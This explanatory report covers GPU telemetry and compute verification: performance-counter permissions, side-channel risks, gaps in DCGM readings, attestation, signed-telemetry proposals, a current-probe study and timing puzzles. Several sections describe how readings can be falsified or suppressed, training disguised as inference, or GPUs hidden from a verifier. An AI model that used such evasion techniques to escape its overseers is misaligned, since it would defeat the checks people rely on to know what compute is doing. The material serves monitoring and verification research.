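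The R610 driver has separate permissions for profiling one's own program and profiling the whole device. An administrator can't limit either permission to one GPU, but each works only on GPUs the user can already access. An older driver setting can still open the profiling counters to everyone, and it overrides the new permissions. An auditor has to check both the older setting and the new permissions, because the flag for the older setting doesn't show whether the new permissions have been granted.

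Many operators have a reason to lift the restriction, since developers need the counters to make their programs faster. Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users* gives customers of the cloud provider Crusoe instructions for doing so. In another forum thread, *Gpu-metrics-set not found for GH200*, one reply calls open access "a huge security hole" on shared systems, while a user objects that requiring administrator rights for all hardware profiling is impractical.

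### The side-channel attacks behind the restriction

NVIDIA attributes the restriction to its November 2018 response to a study called *Rendered Insecure: GPU Side Channel Attacks are Practical*. A side channel is an indirect source of information, such as the time a computation takes or the memory it uses. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes three attacks of this kind between programs that share a GPU:

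- A spy program identified websites from GPU memory use or performance counters.
- It monitored a user's web activity and typing from the timing of keystrokes.
- It worked out the structure of a neural network from its use of shared GPU resources.

The links between GPUs also have counters. *NVBleed* (2025), a study of attacks through NVLink, lists one for the total bytes a GPU has received over all its NVLink connections.

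Despite the restriction, ordinary users can still get part of this information by reading how much device memory is in use. The survey lists the interface for this as an alternative to the performance counters.

A monitoring system can also accidentally bypass the restriction. The exporter publishes tensor activity, device-memory activity and PCIe traffic over HTTP, so anyone who can reach its port can read counters that the driver would block them from reading directly. Values averaged over 30 seconds are too coarse to time keystrokes, but they could show when another customer starts a training run. An operator should allow only the monitoring database to connect to that port.

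Restricting access protects users' privacy, but it doesn't make the readings more trustworthy. It also means the collector needs high privileges, which make it a more valuable target. On newer drivers, an operator could test whether the collector works with PERFMON instead of the much broader SYS_ADMIN.

### Gaps with harmless causes

Missing readings don't prove anyone interfered, because developers have to pause DCGM's profiling to use their own tools. The error message in *NCU CLI fails to profile a kernel*, a forum thread about NVIDIA's Nsight Compute profiler, tells users to make sure DCGM isn't collecting at the same time.

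The A100 user had the same conflict with Nsight Systems, another profiler. Stopping the DCGM service didn't resolve it, because the exporter was running separately in a container. The profiler worked only after the user stopped both. Stopping both also ends the collection of power, temperature and memory readings, whereas pausing profiling leaves those readings available. Someone replied in the thread that turning DCGM off temporarily is typically not a problem, but a security team would lose its record for that period.

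Software bugs also cause gaps in the readings. NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes* describe an NVML bug that left the memory temperature blank on r545 drivers. The pattern of missing values can narrow down the cause.

| What the record shows | Likely harmless cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling fields are blank on every GPU in a server, but power is normal | Someone paused profiling | The record of approved pauses |
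| Every field from a server stops | A restart, a network fault or a stopped collector | The server's boot time and network logs |
| One field is blank on many servers | A driver or DCGM bug | The software versions |
| Some profiling fields are zero while power is high | Multiplexing or a collector fault | Other profiling fields and the sampling rate |

#### Why a gap should raise an alert

A rule that fires above 250 watts can't fire if an intruder suppresses the power readings, and the dashboard may show as little activity as it does for an idle server. The operator therefore needs a separate rule for missing data, such as an alert after three consecutive readings fail to arrive. That rule has to run on another machine, because an intruder could disable it on the GPU server.

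Approved pauses should go into a log that records the server, the time and the person responsible. If developers pause profiling once a month on each server in a 1,000-server cluster, there will be about 33 gaps a day. If 95 percent of the pauses are logged, fewer than two a day need investigation.

The energy counter can show roughly what happened during a gap in the readings. If it rises by 360,000 joules over 20 missing minutes, the GPU drew an average of 300 watts. A card idling at 45 watts would have used 54,000 joules. If the total is lower after the gap than before, the driver probably reloaded and reset the counter.

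This calculation requires an honest host. An administrator who replaces the readings with false ones need not leave a gap at all.

#### Testing with a known load

The load test that reveals a field's averaging window can also check whether readings reach the database correctly. On an idle A100, a ten-second tensor load from NVIDIA's load generator, dcgmproftester, should produce a tensor activity reading of about 0.93 while it runs. A 30-second average that covers the whole test should be about 0.31. Separate loads can test other fields, such as device-memory activity and PCIe traffic.

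The operator should take the result from the database rather than the generator's own output. In NVIDIA's example, the command turns off the generator's validation step, so the generator prints a DCGM value of 0.000 on every line while a separate DCGM monitor shows 0.93.

A failed test can reveal a misspelled metric name, a paused counter or a collector that reads the wrong GPU. The test is worth repeating after each driver update and at irregular times in between. A successful test doesn't prove that the readings can be trusted, since an intruder who controls the host could report the test correctly and falsify other readings.

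### What remains in confidential-computing mode?

Confidential computing protects a virtual machine from the server that runs it, so that even the server's administrator can't read its data. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a mode for Hopper GPUs in which each confidential virtual machine gets one whole GPU. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange encrypted data through a staging buffer.

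Only the customer can query NVML, as on any GPU assigned whole to a virtual machine. The customer doesn't have to trust the provider's operating system, but the provider has to rely on whatever readings the customer chooses to share.

The profiling counters may be unavailable even to the customer. In the forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a reply contrasts full encryption with a "devtools" mode that gives profilers access to the performance counters. This implies that full mode blocks them. NVIDIA's *HCC Whitepaper v1.0*, on confidential computing with the H100, covers performance counters directly after side-channel attacks, which suggests that the restriction, like the one for ordinary users, is meant to prevent those attacks.

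Later drivers may allow more profiling in full mode, and NVIDIA doesn't appear to publish a list of the DCGM fields available in each mode. Basic readings such as power and memory use are probably still available, because they don't depend on the profiling hardware. Operators should plan to do without readings of tensor activity and outgoing PCIe traffic (field 1009) until they have tested the known loads on their own GPU and driver. Devtools mode isn't a substitute in production because it removes some of the protection.

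A team that loses field 1009 loses its best GPU signal of an unexpected weight read, but in exchange it gets better protection against some thefts. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the H100 has dedicated hardware to encrypt PCIe traffic, so a listening device like the one in *Hermes Attack* should capture only encrypted data.

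Monfared and colleagues note that low-cost physical attacks have broken confidential computing and that NVIDIA considers advanced physical attacks out of scope. They add that confidential computing mode doesn't guarantee an accurate account of how much work the GPU has done.

### Readings through the management controller

Many servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the machine and monitor its hardware even when the operating system has crashed. If the manufacturer has connected it to the GPUs, it can read their power and temperature out of band. An intruder who controls only the operating system would then have to compromise the controller too in order to falsify those readings.

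The two sets of readings are most useful when compared. If NVML reports 60 watts for ten minutes while the controller reports 350, at least one of them is wrong and the operator should investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence that the readings are correct, because both may come from the same sensor on the GPU. The controller also has its own firmware and passwords, so an operator should keep it on a separate network and limit what the host can change on it.

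A power meter outside the server does not rely on the GPU's sensor. Rahman and Tajdari checked NVML's power readings during 49 workloads on a desktop computer against a smart plug that measured the whole computer, matching timestamps to within half a second. On an eight-GPU server that draws 8,000 watts, such a meter could expose a GPU that is reported as idle but draws 600 watts. A 50-watt discrepancy on one GPU would be hidden by normal changes in fan and processor power.

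Power and temperature readings can show that a GPU is busy, but not which process is using it or how many bytes it has sent to the host, so they can't replace the full set of counters.

### Fleet Intelligence and attestation

NVIDIA's free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, combines telemetry with integrity checks. An open-source agent on each server collects readings through DCGM and other tools, then sends them to NVIDIA's cloud. An intruder who later takes over the server can't simply delete the copies already stored in the cloud. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes the agent as "in-band", so its readings still pass through the host's operating system.

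The integrity check uses attestation, a way for a device to prove which firmware and configuration it is running. It has three steps:

1. The agent obtains measurements from the GPU, signed with a certificate on the device.
2. An NVIDIA service compares them with reference values that NVIDIA creates when it builds the GPU's firmware.
3. The service returns a pass or a fail, which appears in the operator's inventory.

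Passing an attestation check is good evidence that the GPU is genuine and that its firmware matches a known version. The check doesn't cover the power, clock and memory readings, which the agent collects separately. A server could therefore pass at 02:00 and send a false power reading at 14:00, even though nobody has modified the GPU. Passing also doesn't show that the operating system is free of intruders or that the current workload is approved.

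The integrity check runs daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so owners of Hopper GPUs such as the H100 get telemetry without the integrity check.

### Proposals for signed telemetry

Signing the readings themselves would partly solve this problem. O'Gara and colleagues propose on-chip meters that record activity such as clock cycles. A protected part of the chip would sign the results with a private key that never leaves the device, and an outside verifier would check the signature with the matching public key. If the host changed a signed reading from 350 watts to 60, the check would fail.

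The signature has to be added close to the meter. If ordinary software can pass a false value to the signing hardware, the result is a valid signature on a false reading. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their method would need against a hostile operator:

- Software can't alter a counter value before the monitor reads it.
- The GPU signs each reading together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so the operator can't replay yesterday's readings.
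- The monitor proves that it is running the approved software and classifier.

O'Gara and colleagues doubt that management software such as DCGM could enforce rules securely, because operators might find cheap ways around it. They also describe attacks on their own proposal, including tampering with the meters and splitting work across several data centers. An operator could report accurate readings from 900 GPUs and leave out another 100, so the verifier also needs a complete inventory of the operator's GPUs.

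*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) goes further by proposing certificates for whole workloads. The operator would declare whether a job is training or inference and where in memory its weights and data are, and the hardware would help check the declaration. This requires secure boot, which stops a chip from starting unapproved firmware, and the secure boot must also reveal tampering. The paper acknowledges that an operator could build a cluster that mixes compliant chips with malicious ones.

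### A current probe on one H200

In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp reported results from a measurement that avoids the GPU's software completely. They clamped a current probe around the cable that powers an H200 NVL. The probe detects the magnetic field from changes in current, and an auditor could own it and read it without the operator's software.

The dataset contains 930 ordinary traces, each five seconds long and sampled at 10 megahertz, or about 50 million readings per trace. Of these, 510 cover training and 170 cover inference, using 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 cover 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU.

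Gargiulo and Kulp tested a classifier made of two random forests. The first classified traces as AI work or other work, and the second separated training from inference. They used 30 features, mostly the share of the signal at different frequencies. On language models that were not in its training data, the classifier was 97 percent accurate. Labelling every trace as training would have been 55 percent accurate. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.955 over the three classes.

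The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the program changes the model's weights. It is quieter than the calculations before it and has a different mix of frequencies. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz. Accuracy was still about 95 percent after the researchers reduced the sampling rate to 38,000 readings a second, so cheaper equipment might be good enough.

#### Disguises

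The researchers also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference. The table gives the detection rates for a classifier trained only on ordinary work and for one also trained on the other three disguises. The ranges reflect differences between language models.

| Disguise | Trained on ordinary work | Also trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the optimizer update into pieces | 100% | 100% |
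| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| LoRA with decoys, after adding a special rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

LoRA trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights, so its optimizer update is short. In this disguise, the update took up only about 1 percent of the trace, or 50 milliseconds. The special rule looks for a brief, deep dip in the signal with mostly low frequencies. NVML's one-second average would blur such a dip. If power fell by 300 watts for 50 milliseconds, the average would fall by only 15 watts.

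Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on the ordinary traces. When they set the threshold using some traces and tested it on others, it did cause extra false alarms.

The paper's comparison with NVML telemetry mistakenly uses 98.2 percent for unseen disguises instead of 95.2 percent (92.2 with the hardest cases). This error weakens Gargiulo and Kulp's own argument for a probe. Even with the correct figures, the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different hardware, disguises and recording lengths.

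#### What one card can't show

All the traces came from a single H200, and another might produce a slightly different signal. The experiment also didn't include training across several GPUs, which is how developers train large models. GPUs powered through a shared circuit board have no separate cable to clamp, so the probe would need another attachment point.

The recordings were also easier to classify than work in a real data center might be. The inference workloads processed prompts but never generated text, although generation is a large part of a chatbot GPU's work. Every training trace contained at least one complete optimizer update, but if a large training run updates only once every 20 seconds, most five-second recordings would miss the update.

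The probe doesn't respond to steady current, so it can't check whether NVML's average power reading is correct. An auditor would also need regular access to the building and a way to detect interference with the probe. But false software readings can't change the current in the cable, so the operator has to alter the work or the hardware to deceive the probe. The four software disguises all slowed training considerably.

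### Timing puzzles for an untrusted host

Monfared and colleagues use a different kind of evidence, the time a GPU takes to solve a problem. They consider four situations:

- Neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy.
- A protected area on the host is trustworthy, but the GPU isn't.
- Both use confidential computing.
- The whole host is trustworthy, but the GPU isn't.

In the first and hardest case, an outside computer sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures the delay with its own clock. A GPU busy with other work should respond more slowly. The researchers tested three types of puzzle, which load different parts of the chip. In one, the GPU searches for a hash with a required pattern. In another, it performs steps that must be done in order, and in the third, it multiplies large matrices on the tensor cores. Language models running on the same GPU delayed the answers, and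 larger models generally caused longer delays.

Hash puzzles need many repetitions because luck affects each solution time. The times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The average of n puzzles has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√n, which is 10 percent for 100 puzzles and 5 percent for 400, so a small slowdown would take a long time to detect. The step-by-step puzzles gave much more consistent times.

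#### Checking what is in memory

A fourth test checks whether the GPU's memory is free for the verifier's data. On an H100, Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of device memory with random data. The verifier sent fresh random numbers at unpredictable times, and the GPU had to combine them with parts of the stored data and return a hash. If the data was in the host's memory instead, the GPU had to fetch it over PCIe, which added more than 350 milliseconds.

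When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same GPU, the device didn't have enough memory for both the model and the test data, so part of the test data moved to the host and the answers became visibly slower. To pass the test on an 80-gigabyte card, an operator would have to leave 60 gigabytes for the verifier, which leaves room only for small models.

The memory test used little extra power because it ran only occasionally, but it made most of the device memory unavailable for legitimate work. The other puzzles ran continuously, increased power use and reduced the language models' output. Either drawback would be hard to accept on a busy commercial server.

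The results reveal contention for the GPU but not its cause, since an approved inference job could delay an answer as much as a secret training run. The researchers also propose recognizing the GPU from tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic, but this identifies only the GPU model, so another H100 could answer the puzzles while the one under suspicion did something else. Monfared and colleagues accept that possibility in their threat model and leave detection thresholds and error rates to future work.
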